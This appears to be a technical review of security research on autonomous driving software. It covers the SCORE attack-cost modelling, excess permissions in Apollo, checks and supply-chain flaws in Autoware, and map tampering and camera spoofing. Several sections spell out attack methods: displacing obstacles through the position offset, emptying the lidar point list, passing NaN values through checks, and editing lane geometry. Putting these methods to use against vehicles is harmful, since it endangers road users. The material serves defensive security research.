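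One program can attack another only if it can reach it over the network or through the operating system. SCORE works out these links from the diagrams and records the attacker's position on each. The attacker may control one of the two programs that normally communicate, sit on the route between them, or merely be able to reach the target. SCORE calculates the difficulty of a step by adding the difficulty of breaking the communication protocol to that of breaking the target program's protection. If the attacker has stolen the right security key, the protocol adds no difficulty. Some steps need several compromised programs acting together.

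The state of the whole system is the list of all component states plus a record of which keys the attacker has stolen. An attack is a series of steps with costs κ₁, κ₂ and so on, and its total cost is

C = κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κₙ

SCORE searches for the series of attack steps with the lowest total that puts a chosen component into a chosen state. Hutzler and colleagues treat this series as the most likely attack, following an approach from the French cybersecurity agency. They also assume that the attacker knows the system completely and can use a stolen key anywhere. Both assumptions are pessimistic, which is reasonable for a design check.

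The 2024 version adds monitoring. Suppose a step with cost κ takes the system from state c₁ to state c₂. With a monitor in place, there are two possible results:

- For a cost of κ, the attacker triggers the monitor, and the system enters the fallback for c₂.
- For a cost of κ + μ(c₂), the attacker bypasses the monitor and reaches c₂.

Here μ(c₂) is the extra cost of the bypass. The fallback might switch off one program or disconnect the whole car from the Internet.

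### A toy example

Suppose an attacker wants a car's planner to use a false speed limit, and each step of the attack has an invented cost. Corrupting the map server costs 6 and getting the car to accept the altered map costs 1, for a total of 7. Taking over the car's communication unit costs 9 and overwriting the stored map costs 3, for a total of 12. The server route is cheaper, but monitoring would change that if it added more than 5 to the cost of the server route alone.

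The carmaker now adds a monitor that checks incoming maps and costs 4 to bypass. If an attacker spends 7, he triggers the fallback and the car rejects the map. Getting the false limit to the planner costs him 11, which is still less than 12, so he would choose the server again.

If the monitor costs 6 to bypass, the server route costs 13 and the route through the car becomes the cheapest.

| Cost of bypassing the monitor | Server route | Route through the car | Cheapest way to the planner | Cost of triggering the fallback |
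| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 7 | 12 | 7 | – |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

If bypassing the monitor on the server route costs μ, the minimum attack cost is 7 + μ or 12, whichever is lower. Once μ exceeds 5, improving the monitor does not raise this minimum, and the carmaker would do better to protect the communication unit. A better monitor also does not raise the cost of triggering the fallback. If the fallback stops the car, an attacker who only wants to block a road can do so at a cost of 7.

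### The Level 2 case study

Hutzler and colleagues applied SCORE to the electronics of a connected Level 2 vehicle. The vehicle has separate networks for the engine, body, chassis and driver assistance, the last of which includes a camera, lidar and radars. A central gateway separates these critical parts from the Internet. The model also includes systems outside the car: the Internet, a dealership that can diagnose and update the car, satellite positioning, and the carmaker's servers, which deliver software and navigation maps.

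Attackers can enter at seven points. They may start on the Internet, in a dealership or inside the carmaker's network, interfere with satellite signals or Bluetooth, attack the radio link of the access card, or connect physically to the car's wiring. With the attackers included, the model has 59 automata with four states each, which allows up to 4⁵⁹ (about 3 × 10³⁵) combinations of states, not counting stolen keys.

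That number made a direct search impractical, and the team stopped their attempt after a few hours. They then guessed a cost, checked whether any attack fell below it, and narrowed the guess until the program could find the exact minimum in a few minutes.

The team considered three kinds of damage and set a minimum acceptable attack cost for each. A design passes if every attack costs at least the minimum for the damage it causes.

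| Damage | Acceptable cost | Cheapest attack listed | Cheapest with monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle theft | 80 | 90, from a dealership | 90, from a dealership |
| Sabotage of driver assistance | 80 | 80, from the Internet to the brake controller | 100, from the Internet through a dealership |
| Disturbing the driver | 40 | 45, from the Internet to the media player | 45, through a connected phone |

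In one of the sabotage attacks, an attacker on the Internet corrupts the program that relays map data into the car, at a cost of 50. Passing the false data to a navigation program adds 20, and passing it to the program that makes driver-assistance decisions adds 15, for a total of 85. Every component on the route ends up in the bad-data state, so the attacker doesn't have to run his own code inside the vehicle.

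The figure of 85 measures how hard it is to deliver false map data. The model does not distinguish a false speed limit from a false lane, or predict how the car will respond. Whether a false speed limit makes the car speed depends on the planner and the supervising driver. Hutzler and colleagues acknowledge that some dangers depend on facts SCORE leaves out, such as whether the car is moving.

All the listed attacks are within the acceptable costs, though the attack on the brake controller is exactly at its limit. That attack also has a slightly lower cost than the map route, so in this model an intruder who wanted to cause only one crash would have little reason to attack the map. The map becomes more attractive if he wants to affect many cars at once, but SCORE's costs do not measure the number of cars affected.

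The verdict also depends on where attacks are assumed to start. For sabotage, the team listed only attacks from the Internet. In a theft scenario, however, they put the cost of corrupting a dealership's diagnostic device at 30 for an attacker already inside the dealership and 55 for one on the Internet. With the paper's costs for the other steps added, the attacker inside the dealership would reach the driver-assistance program at a total cost of 30 + 5 + 20 + 5 + 15 = 75, below the acceptable minimum of 80. The team also listed no attacks that start inside the carmaker's network, although the carmaker delivers the maps. They present the study as an illustration of the method, and a full assessment would have to include attacks from both starting points.

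### The effect of monitoring in the case study

The team then added monitors to three gateway programs. One relays map data, one relays diagnostics and updates, and one relays Internet media. Bypassing a monitor adds 30 to the cost of an attack. If the media monitor detects an attack, the car loses its online entertainment. If either of the other monitors detects one, the central gateway shuts down and cuts the car off from the outside world.

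The monitor raises the cost of the map route from 85 to 115. As in the toy example, though, the attacker can now save money by taking another route. He can corrupt a dealership's diagnostic device for 55, wait for the car to be plugged in, and reach the driver-assistance program for a total of 100. The monitor therefore adds only 15 to the cost of attacking this program. The paper gives 105 for this route and for a similar one to the brakes, but the listed steps add up to 100 in both cases. With either figure, the dealership route is cheaper than the monitored map route.

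For the other two kinds of damage, monitoring does not change the least demanding attack. A thief in a dealership still needs 90, and an attacker who reaches the media player through the driver's phone still needs 45. A carmaker that looked only at the monitored routes would overestimate the improvement.

The fallback also creates a new target. An attacker on the Internet can make the gateway shut down at a cost of 50, far less than that of any listed sabotage attack. Losing the connection is mostly an inconvenience in a Level 2 car, but it could be more serious at Level 4. Benyahya and colleagues note that a remote operator may have to guide a Level 4 vehicle to a safe state after an attack. A fallback that cut all communication would also cut off that operator.

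The case study also covers live data. An attacker first steals a network key from the carmaker's diagnostic and update centre for 35. He then installs malware on the media gateway for 55, bypassing its monitor. Finally, he falsifies the data from two sensors at once for 20, which gives the perception program a false picture of the road. He has to falsify both because their data partly confirm each other. The total is 110, compared with 115 for the monitored map route when the car is not connected to a dealership.

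By the experts' ratings, the live picture and the stored map are about equally hard to falsify. This is a little surprising, because the car checks live data against several sensors, while the map comes from outside the car. But the experts rated the map gateway as strongly protected and assumed that the links between sensors and perception are usually weak. The result could easily be different for another manufacturer's car.

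### Who decides the costs

The main objection to SCORE is that its results depend on numbers chosen by experts. In the case study, the gateway program for diagnostics and updates accounts for 50 of the 80 points needed to reach the brakes. If the experts had rated the program at 45, which the team would still class as strong protection, the total would have been 75 and the same design would have failed.

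Other risk assessments have the same weakness. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps they examined in the standard method depend on expert opinion. They propose an "objectivity index", the average of four marks between 0 and 1 for the experts' certainty, review by other groups, use of measurable tools, and impartiality. In their demonstration, impartiality scored only 0.5 because the experts came from carmakers. The index can show that a rating is doubtful, but the same experts award the marks, and a low mark doesn't correct the rating.

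Klaudel and Rataj, who also worked on the 2024 study, had already proposed an answer in 2021. In their method, experts agree on general classes of components, such as a basic web proxy and a proxy with advanced security, and on how difficult it is to attack each class from each position. Engineers can reuse the resulting table for other vehicles instead of estimating the difficulty separately for every component of every car.

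This makes comparisons between designs fairer. If the experts overestimate every cost by a factor of two, the cheapest route in each design and the order of the designs stay the same. The table is less helpful for deciding whether a design is safe enough, because the acceptable cost must be on the same scale. If the experts overrate one class, such as map gateways, the carmaker may focus on the wrong route.

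Klaudel and Rataj also defend using general costs instead of known security holes. They argue that a designer would close any known hole, and that nobody can model an unknown one. They give the example of a real car that attackers could reach through an open port on the mobile network. The argument is good during design, when the software may not exist yet. It is weaker once the car is on sale, since researchers keep finding holes and one of them can make a "strong" gateway easy to pass. Hutzler and colleagues hope to update the costs automatically from a public database of vulnerabilities.

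Adding up the steps causes a separate problem. Experts may find it natural to rate difficulty from zero to five stars, but four one-star steps are not as hard as one four-star step. Klaudel and Rataj therefore convert stars to costs with

c = q · exp(as)

where s is the number of stars, q is a multiplier for the quality of the target program, and a sets how steeply the cost rises. With a = 1 and q = 1, a one-star step costs 2.7 and a four-star step costs 54.6, so it takes more than 20 easy steps to equal the hard one. With a = 0.5, five easy steps already cost more than the hard one. The choice of a can therefore decide whether the cheapest attack is a long series of easy steps through the car or a single difficult break-in at the server.

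They also planned to collect estimates from several experts and use the whole range. In the toy example, suppose the experts' estimates for corrupting the map server run from 3 to 9. Without a monitor, the total for the server route is between 4 and 10, always below the 12 for the route through the car. Bypassing the monitor adds 4, so the total becomes 8 to 14, and the experts would no longer agree on which route to protect first. The 2024 case study uses a single figure for each step, so it doesn't show which of its rankings would hold if experts disagreed.

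### From costs to probabilities

Even if every cost is accurate, the lowest-cost attack does not show how many other attacks are possible. SCORE gives the same result for a car with one attack route through the map at a cost of 85 and a car with ten separate routes at that cost, though the second car gives an attacker more chances. A probabilistic model can account for all the routes. If one route to the planner succeeds with a probability of 0.2 and an independent one with a probability of 0.1, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, provided that the attacker tries both.

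Attack routes in a car are seldom independent, because many pass through the same gateway. In 2025, Kuikka, Pykälä and colleagues published a probabilistic method for attack graphs that combines paths where they join and allows for loops. They developed it for computer networks. An analyst using it on a vehicle would still have to estimate the probability of every step, and an estimate of 0.2 for breaking into a map server could be just as subjective as an attack cost of 50.

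## What code analysis has found in driving software

The attack costs and probabilities in threat models are mostly expert estimates. Analysing the source code can replace some of these estimates with facts, such as which programs can change a given record, but it can't show how easily an intruder could take over one of those programs. Most published results come from Apollo, Autoware and openpilot, an open-source Level 2 driver-assistance system.

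### Excess permissions

*AVGuardian* (Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, 2020) searched Apollo 5.0 for message fields that modules could read or change without needing to. A field is one item in a message, such as the speed in a message about the vehicle's position. In publish-subscribe messaging, a permission normally covers a whole topic, so a module that needs one field of a message receives them all. Apollo and Autoware each had 60 to 80 types of message, some with dozens of fields.

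A module has an excess read permission if it receives a field and never uses it. It has an excess write permission if it only copies a field from another message, because the messaging software would also let it change the value. Excess write permissions matter more for road-object data, although an excess read permission can help an attacker choose when to act. For example, one Apollo module received the car's speed without using it, so an attacker in that module could wait until the car was going fast.

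Code analysis found that modules in Apollo and Autoware rarely had access to a topic they didn't need at all, so stricter permissions for whole topics would not have helped much.

### The search through Apollo's code

Apollo 5.0 had about 400,000 lines of code, 20 modules and 71 message topics. The search tool, also called AVGuardian, uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. It takes a compiler's simplified form of the code, maps every order in which the instructions could run, and follows each message field along those paths.

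The tool finds excess read permissions by starting where a message arrives and looking for any instruction that uses a given field or a copy of it. If no path contains such an instruction, the module doesn't need the field. The tool finds excess write permissions by labelling each step a value passes through as "copy" or "modify". If every path to publication has only "copy" labels for a field, the module doesn't need to change that field.

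Two features of driving software complicate this search. Apollo often chooses between several versions of a function only when the program runs, for example when developers offer alternative planning algorithms, so the tool examines them all. Messages also arrive in an unpredictable order, and a module may store a value from one message and use it when the next arrives, so the tool accounts for every order. Without these precautions, the tool would have wrongly reported 23 read permissions and 7 write permissions as unnecessary. Removing a permission that a module needs could be dangerous because it might break the driving software.

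The tool found 520 excess read permissions among 749 received fields (69.4%) and 61 excess write permissions among 203 published fields (30%). To check these results, the team ran the modules on four recordings of Baidu's test drives and on more than 10,000 randomly varied values for each field. They then inspected by hand the fields that no run had used or changed. They found no false reports and three missed permissions. The people who built the tool also judged the doubtful cases, so an independent check would have been more convincing.

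Most of the 581 excess permissions are probably harmless, but Hong and colleagues identified nine that have consequences for security or privacy. Five of these are write permissions. One could displace obstacles, one could make them look smaller, two could remove them, and one affects the indicator lights. The read permissions could expose the car's speed, location, route or identification number.

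The team found the problem in an older version of Autoware as well as in Apollo. A program that passed on steering, acceleration and braking commands could have changed all of them.

### A displaced obstacle and an empty list

The team used two of the write permissions to construct attacks on the live object list. Each starts in a sensor driver.

The displacement attack exploits a change of coordinates. A sensor measures where an obstacle is relative to the car, and the perception software converts this to a position in the outside world with

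y = Ax + b

where x is the measured position, A is a matrix that represents the car's orientation, and b is the car's own position. A program in the satellite-positioning driver supplies A and b by copying them from another message. If an intruder in that program adds an error δ to b, the result is

Ax + (b + δ) = y + δ

so every obstacle moves by δ. The planner gets the car's own position from a separate message, which stays correct. A van in the car's lane can therefore appear further away and in the next lane. The shift also moves everything else on the list, so in heavy traffic it might put some other vehicle in the car's path and make it brake. The attack probably works best on a fairly empty road.

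The other attack empties the list. A program in the lidar driver corrects the point cloud for the car's movement and copies the cloud's stated dimensions from the incoming message. If the intruder sets one of those dimensions to zero, the perception software reads no points and detects no obstacles.

The team tested both attacks on sensor data from a real drive in Sunnyvale, California. They fed the altered messages to Apollo's perception software and replayed the resulting obstacle lists in its simulator. The simulated car stopped in front of the obstacles when given the correct list, but hit one when either attack ran for five seconds. The team chose five seconds because Apollo's prediction software could keep an obstacle on record for that long after the perception software stopped detecting it.

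These simulations show that a false field could pass through Apollo's software and cause a collision, which code analysis alone could not have shown. However, they used only one traffic scene, recorded for an early version of Apollo. Sensor fusion might defeat the lidar attack, but the displacement attack could be harder to detect because it could affect every sensor whose measurements go through the same conversion.

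### The assumption of a compromised module

Both attacks assume that the intruder already has full control of one module. He can read every message it receives, publish anything its permissions allow, and switch off any protection inside it. Hong and colleagues defend this assumption on three grounds:

- Earlier research on the Robot Operating System (ROS), the messaging software that Apollo originally used, made the same assumption.
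- A defence is more valuable if it works against a strong attacker.
- Sensor drivers are realistic targets. Researchers had already broken into cars remotely through devices such as Bluetooth and mobile connections, and Apollo's developers had fixed programming errors in several of its drivers.

The argument about strong attackers is a good reason to build a defence, but it isn't evidence of how likely the attacks are. The errors in the drivers are better evidence. They included reading beyond the end of an array and using variables before setting them, mistakes that can sometimes let an attacker run their own code. The team did not use any of these errors to take over a driver, and only sketched a possible route from a flaw in a GPS receiver's software to a memory error in Apollo's driver.

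The assumption may underestimate the attacker in one respect. The team considered it less realistic for an attacker to compromise several modules, but noted that all the modules typically run on one computer. An intruder who controls one program there might be able to attack the others through the operating system, as the SCORE model allows.

Apollo's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid under this threat model. This is good evidence that a compromised driver could have these effects in the open-source code, but it doesn't establish that an intruder could compromise the driver, or that Baidu's robotaxis had the same weakness. The developers thought the excess permissions probably came from Apollo's open message format, which they had chosen in order to encourage outside contributions.

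### Signed fields

AVGuardian also includes a repair, which works inside the messaging software so that developers don't have to rewrite the modules. It deals with excess read permissions by blanking the unused fields before a message leaves the publisher. For excess write permissions, it uses digital signatures:

1. The module that first produces a value signs it, together with the time, using a private key.
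2. The next module copies the value and the signature into its own message.
3. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. If the module in between has changed the value, the check fails.
4. After a failed check, the receiver gets the latest value directly from the original module.

The receiver uses the signed time to reject old messages that an intruder has saved and sent again. This works well against the displacement attack because, in the recorded drive, only position messages at least four seconds old would have moved the obstacles out of the lane, while genuine messages arrived within 0.11 seconds.

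A message that is only one step out of date is harder to detect. With the time limit set to catch 99% of such repeats, the receiver also rejected up to 5.5% of genuine messages, depending on the topic. The rate was highest for the car's own position. At ten position messages a second, that would mean a false alarm about every two seconds, so developers would have to loosen the limit for that topic.

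The repair added little delay. On a server running Apollo with recorded data, the average time from a new position estimate to the resulting control command rose from 110 to 118 milliseconds. The longest delay was 138 milliseconds, 28 more than the original average. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 centimetres in 8 milliseconds and 39 centimetres in 28.

The test covered only three fields, however. Each signature took about 1.8 milliseconds, so signing many more fields could add a noticeable delay unless the car had special hardware. The test also used 1024-bit RSA keys, which are too short by current standards, and longer keys would slow signing further.

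A signature can protect only a value that the module in between has no reason to change. Signing therefore works well against the displacement attack, where the program only copies the car's position. It is much less effective for the lidar driver, where the program has to change the positions of the points to correct for the car's movement. An intruder who controlled that program could presumably falsify the points and leave the signed dimensions alone. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that AVGuardian can't detect false values in fields that a module may legitimately change, or detect when a module withholds its messages.

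A central check might catch some of these attacks. *AVMaestro* (Zhang, Singapuram and colleagues, 2022), whose team included several of the same researchers, added code to Apollo 6.0 that sends data from the whole driving system to one checking program. Such a program could detect, for example, that half the lidar points had disappeared between two modules. The team reported an almost negligible delay and found that using data from the whole system made existing intrusion-detection methods more accurate. But the central program would be an attractive target, because an intruder who controlled it could disable all its checks.

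### Changes in Apollo and Autoware

AVGuardian's findings describe Apollo as it was in about 2019, and the repair it proposed was already out of date when the work was published. Apollo replaced ROS with Cyber RT in version 3.5 (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025, *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*). Hong and colleagues found the excess permissions in a later version but built and timed their repair on ROS. A repair for Cyber RT would need new code and new measurements.

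Dantas and colleagues found that Cyber RT in Apollo 7.0 did not restrict each module to its own topics by default. Hong and colleagues had assumed that SROS, a security extension for ROS, would at least impose this restriction. Without it, an intruder would not even need the right program to have an excess permission.

The assumption about SROS was optimistic even for ROS. According to *Securing Swarms* (2025), security extensions such as SROS were not developed or maintained well enough to protect the original ROS adequately.

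Autoware has moved to ROS 2, which exchanges messages through an industrial standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). ROS 2 has a new security extension, SROS2, that can check each module's identity, limit which topics it can access and encrypt its messages, but developers have to set it up. Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman (2026) explain in *LLMSec-AV* that without SROS2, any program with access to the DDS network may publish messages or change settings.

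Many of the permissions that AVGuardian found would remain even with SROS2, because it controls access to topics, not to individual fields. SROS2 also cannot verify that a message is true. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that SROS2's protections apply only once a message has entered the communication system. If an intruder takes over the perception module and sends false obstacles, SROS2 will deliver them with the same protections as real ones.

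*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes three design flaws in SROS2 that researchers reported in 2022. One let a compromised module keep its access after its certificate had expired or been revoked, which would make it hard to shut out an intruder.

A more recent flaw shows how an attacker might gain control of a module, the step that Hong and colleagues had to assume. In February 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-26011* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, recorded a critical memory error in Nav2, a ROS 2 navigation package for robots, and listed running code remotely as a possible result. An alert about the same flaw, *CVE-2026-26011* (2026), explains that one message with extreme values could corrupt the localisation program's memory. The sender needed no credentials, only access to the same ROS 2 network. Nav2's developers had included a check for the error,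 but compilers leave that type of check out of finished software.

The flaw makes the assumption of a compromised module more plausible for ROS 2 software in general, especially where developers have not set up SROS2. It does not show that Autoware is vulnerable, because Nav2 is a separate package.

### Missing checks in Autoware

A module can protect itself to some extent by checking the data it receives. Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles*, counted such checks in a February 2026 copy of Autoware. They analysed 1,857 source files in 185 packages and found 2,274 checks, most of them of a few kinds:

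| What the code checks | Number of checks |
| --- | --- |
| Whether a value is within a range or past a threshold | 1,789 |
| Whether a list or other container is valid | 391 |
| Whether a value is missing | 43 |
| Whether data are too old or a message is overdue | 22 |
| Whether a number is valid | 6 |

The small number of age checks could be a problem for the live object list. If an intruder blocks new messages and the planner doesn't check the age of the last one, the car may keep driving by an outdated list. The low count suggests a weakness but doesn't prove one, because one well-placed check can protect many modules.

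Invalid numbers can get past an ordinary range check. NaN ("not a number") is a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether it is larger or smaller than a number comes out false. For example, a program might reduce any planned speed above 50 km/h to 50. If the planned speed is NaN, the test for "above 50" is false, so the program passes NaN on unchanged. *LLMSec-AV* gives a similar example in which NaN gets past both steering limits and reaches the steering system.

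Haque and colleagues also found 482 possible routes from an outside input to an output that matters for safety. Their method was approximate and traced routes at the level of whole packages, so some may not exist in practice. They then selected 740 places in the code for closer testing, only two of which were in the map software. The selection favoured code close to the vehicle's controls, so the low count is little evidence either way of the map software's safety.

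The team tested these places by fuzzing, which means running code with many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Each test needed a small program to connect the inputs to Autoware, and two language models wrote these programs. Only 652 of the 2,960 programs got as far as fuzzing. The tests produced 37 crashes, all in substitute code that the models had written in place of parts of Autoware. The team therefore confirmed no weakness in Autoware, but it had hardly tested the real code. Both models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and a stronger model might have done better.

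Language models were more successful at finding suspicious code. For *LLMSec-AV*, Haque and colleagues gave the same two models 161 Autoware functions and compared their reports with 46 places that Autoware's developers had later corrected. The best setup found 76% of these places, but it reported so many problems that reports placed at random in the same functions would have matched 38%. About half of its success could therefore have been luck. Of four conventional analysis programs, one found a single place among its 1,301 alerts, and the other three found none.

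Not all of the 46 places are proven security holes. The team inferred them from how developers had changed the code. It first identified 61 locations, which it merged into the 46, and had high confidence in only 17 of the 61. The team also tried to confirm 187 of the models' reports by fuzzing, but 173 of the test programs failed to compile, and none of the others produced a confirmed fault.

### Flaws in borrowed code

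Driving software also contains a great deal of code that its developers did not write. An intruder might exploit a flaw in this code to reach the road-object data, even if the developers' own modules were secure. In a 2025 supply-chain study, Haque and colleagues searched for such flaws in Apollo, openpilot and Autoware Core (one part of Autoware). They used the program Semgrep to examine both the projects' own code and the outside packages it depends on.

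| Project | Possible flaws in its own code | Flaws found in outside packages | Outside packages scanned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 71 | 91 | 1,515 |
| openpilot | 57 | 1 | 314 |
| Autoware Core | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Semgrep reported zero findings for Autoware Core, which makes it look the safest, but the tool scanned none of its outside packages, so the result is no evidence that those packages are free of flaws. A separate scan compared an inventory of each project's components with databases of known vulnerabilities. It also found nothing in Autoware Core, and it found three vulnerabilities in openpilot.

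Apollo's inventory listed 1,532 components, of which 84 had known vulnerabilities. The scan rated 10 of these as critical, 35 as high, 29 as medium and 10 as low. These ratings describe how serious a flaw is in general, not how it could affect a car. Several of the worst-rated components are JavaScript packages, which developers mostly use for web pages and programming tools, so they are probably not closely connected to the software that detects obstacles or plans a path.

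Apollo depended on versions of tar-fs, a third-party package for unpacking archives, that let a malicious archive overwrite files outside the intended folder. If a car used tar-fs to unpack downloads and kept its map on the same computer, an attacker might be able to replace the map. The study did not establish that any car is set up this way.

Simpler tools that look for risky patterns reported many more possible problems. One flagged 604 in Apollo's C and C++ files, 310 in openpilot's and 26 in Autoware Core's. Such tools often raise false alarms, and the projects differ greatly in size, so the totals are a poor way to rank the projects. The paper's summary of these results also wrongly lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot, although the team examined only 481. The larger number is presumably a count of individual warnings.

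## Simulated tampering with the stored map

Code analysis can show how an intruder might replace a car's stored map, but not how the car would then drive. Researchers can test that by loading an edited map into driving software and watching a simulated car follow it, but very few have. The main study is by Sato and colleagues, most of whom work at Waseda University in Tokyo.

### The Waseda classification

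Sato and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the map format and can work out which roads the target cars are likely to use. The false data reach the car through the supply chain, the update process or an openly editable map. An attacker who controls a supplier's server can set any entry to any value. The update process combines sensor data from many vehicles, so an attacker who uses only fake signs or painted lines is limited to errors that a sensor could record. On an open map such as OpenStreetMap, other contributors can see a false edit and undo it.

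The team then listed the features an attacker might alter, the module each change would affect and the likely result.

| Altered feature | Module affected | Predicted effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lane added, deleted or reshaped | Mission planner, localisation | Car enters the wrong lane |
| Centreline changed | Mission planner, localisation | Car leaves its lane |
| Speed limit or curvature | Behaviour planner | Unsafe acceleration or braking |
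| Lane direction or identity number | Mission planner | Wrong route |
| Sign moved | Localisation | Misleading navigation |
| Sign added, deleted or changed | Perception | Wrong traffic rule |
| False traffic reports | Behaviour and motion planners | Route into congestion or danger |
| Point cloud altered | Localisation, behaviour planner | Less accurate position |

Some of these assignments are a poor fit for Autoware, the software the team used. Autoware's planner takes the stop line directly from the map, so deleting it would affect planning without involving perception. Reshaping a lane can also move the exact path without changing the route, and the team describes setting that path as the motion planner's job. The experiment tested only the shape of a lane and its centreline, so the entries for speed limits and signs are predictions.

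### Widening one lane

Sato and colleagues ran Autoware in AWSIM, a simulator that reproduces city streets in 3D, with an open-source map of Nishi-Shinjuku, a business district in Tokyo. The map divides roads into lanelets, short sections of lane with a left and a right edge. The team chose a junction lanelet 57 metres long and about 3 metres wide, and used a map editor to widen it to 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 metres. The simulated car, a Lexus 1.895 metres wide, started just before this lanelet and had to reach a point beyond the junction.

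The team treated any deviation of more than 0.5 metres from the normal path as unsafe. A 1.9-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3-metre lane has 0.55 metres to spare on each side, so any deviation beyond that would take it over the edge of the real lane.

To compare whole paths, the team used the Fréchet distance,

d(P, Q) = inf over α, β of max over t of ‖P(α(t)) − Q(β(t))‖

where P and Q are the two paths and t runs from 0 to 1. Imagine one person walking along each path. The functions α and β describe how far each has got at time t, and both people may change speed but may not turn back. The maximum is the furthest apart they ever are, and the infimum is the smallest value of this maximum that any choice of walking speeds allows. A car that drives the normal line more slowly therefore scores zero, while one that drives the whole line a metre to the left on a straight road scores one metre.

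| Lane width in the altered map | Deviation of planned path | Deviation of driven path | Car's overlap with the next lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.60 m | 0.05 m |
| 4.0 m | 0.76 m | 0.84 m | 0.29 m |
| 4.5 m | 1.03 m | 1.10 m | 0.54 m |
| 5.0 m | 1.27 m | Stopped early | – |

The driven figures are averages of three runs. The last column is calculated from them, assuming that the car normally drives in the middle of its lane and that the whole deviation is sideways.

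Each extra metre of lane width moved the planned path by about half a metre, as expected if the planner follows the middle of the lane and only one edge has moved. But extending this trend back to the original width of 3 metres gives a deviation of 0.27 metres instead of zero. The real section may have been narrower than 3 metres in places, or the editing may have changed the path in some other way. The team also does not report how much repeated drives on the unaltered map differ, so some of the deviation in the driven path could be ordinary variation.

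The paper is slightly inconsistent about when the attack becomes unsafe. Its text gives a width of more than 4 metres, but the Fréchet distance already exceeds 0.5 metres at a width of 3.5 metres. This is probably because the text refers to measurements at five fixed places along the section, and the largest deviation lay between them.

At 5 metres the car stopped before reaching its destination, because the sudden change in lane width produced a path it could not realistically follow. An attacker who wanted to steer the car somewhere would therefore have to change the width gradually, though a sudden change might be enough for one who only wanted to block the junction.

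The team then extended the lanelet into the opposite lane and added a centreline that joined the neighbouring sections smoothly. The car followed this line closely. Moving the centreline therefore gives an attacker much more precise control than moving an edge, because the attacker can draw the path the car should take. Sato and colleagues show the resulting path in a picture but give no measurements, and they report no collision in any of the tests.

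The experiment is good evidence that Autoware will follow a false lane, but it covers only one junction, one car and one type of map. The team expects the results to apply less to vehicles that depend mainly on live perception, such as Tesla's.

### Stored speed limits, signs and signals

No published experiment seems to have changed a stored speed limit, sign or traffic signal and measured how a car then drove. This is surprising because Autoware's map stores the speed limit as a simple tag on each lane, which should be easier to edit than the lane's shape.

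In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (2023), Zheng, Ying and colleagues assumed that an attacker with access to the map server makes small changes to the map that a car uses to predict how other road users will move. They tested this attack on four prediction models, using recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset. Each model received two seconds of a road user's movement and predicted the next six.

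The average prediction error rose by 29% to 110%, depending on the model and the measure. One model, PGP, stores lanes as chains of points, and the attack moved each point by no more than about a metre in either direction. Without the attack, the best of PGP's ten predictions was off by 1.55 metres after six seconds. An attacker who knew the model's inner workings raised this error to 3.58 metres, and one who could only query it raised the error to 2.92 metres. In one example, the model predicted that a car would change lanes, but the car stayed in its lane.

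PGP's map also records whether a piece of lane lies on a stop line or a pedestrian crossing, but the team didn't change those entries. The study measured only the predictions, so it doesn't show whether a planner would have made the car brake, swerve or hit anything. New observations of the other car should also correct a wrong prediction over the following seconds.

Two studies of accidental faults are also relevant. *DriveFuzz* (2022), which used simulation to search for bugs in driving software, found that one of the simulator's maps listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a valid lane. *SafePlanner* (2026) explains that Apollo handles a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the vehicle and removing it once the vehicle has completed the stop-sign procedure. In one test, the vehicle changed lanes before turning right at a stop sign, Apollo never began the procedure, and the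 vehicle remained stopped permanently. Nobody had altered the map, but the fault suggests that an invented or misplaced stop sign could strand a car as well as make it brake.

The best-known demonstration of a false speed limit used a physical sign. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, researchers at the security company McAfee put a small sticker on a 35 mph sign, which made the cameras of two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph. Both cars sped up by 50 mph (80 km/h). The test shows that a false limit can make a production car speed, at least with the equipment of that time, but not whether the same cars would have accepted one from a map.

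### Maps built while driving

Some vehicles now build their own map as they drive. A machine-learning model uses images from cameras all round the car to map nearby road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, and the planner uses this map much as it would use a stored one. Companies including Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto have adopted this approach. An attacker can falsify such a map without breaking into any system, by changing what the cameras record. This is sensor spoofing, but it produces a false lane or road edge like those in the Waseda experiment.

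Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that online map construction models tend to draw symmetrical roads. When one side of the road turns off and the other continues straight, as at a fork, the model may copy the straight side and leave out the turn. Even without an attack, MapTR, a widely used model, made this mistake in about a third of 100 asymmetrical scenes, and another model made it in 60.

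The team exploited this tendency by digitally adding the light of a bright torch or a printed patch to the roadside in recorded images, placed to obscure the point where the road begins to turn. They then ran MapTR on the images and gave its map to a planner. One version of the attack removes the turn from the map. The other makes the turn appear too early, so the planner may cut across the real kerb.

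In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the single light had failed and found that the model could often reconstruct the turn from another road edge still visible. Their attack, also called TwinIR, adds a second light to hide that edge. It uses near-infrared light, which people can barely see but some cameras record. Both teams used the same 100 scenes, so their results for MapTR are comparable.

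| Attack on MapTR | Scenes with an unreachable destination | Scenes with a path across the real road edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27% | 10% |
| One patch | 44% | 21% |
| One visible light | 44% | 27% |
| Up to two infrared lights | 55% | 30% |

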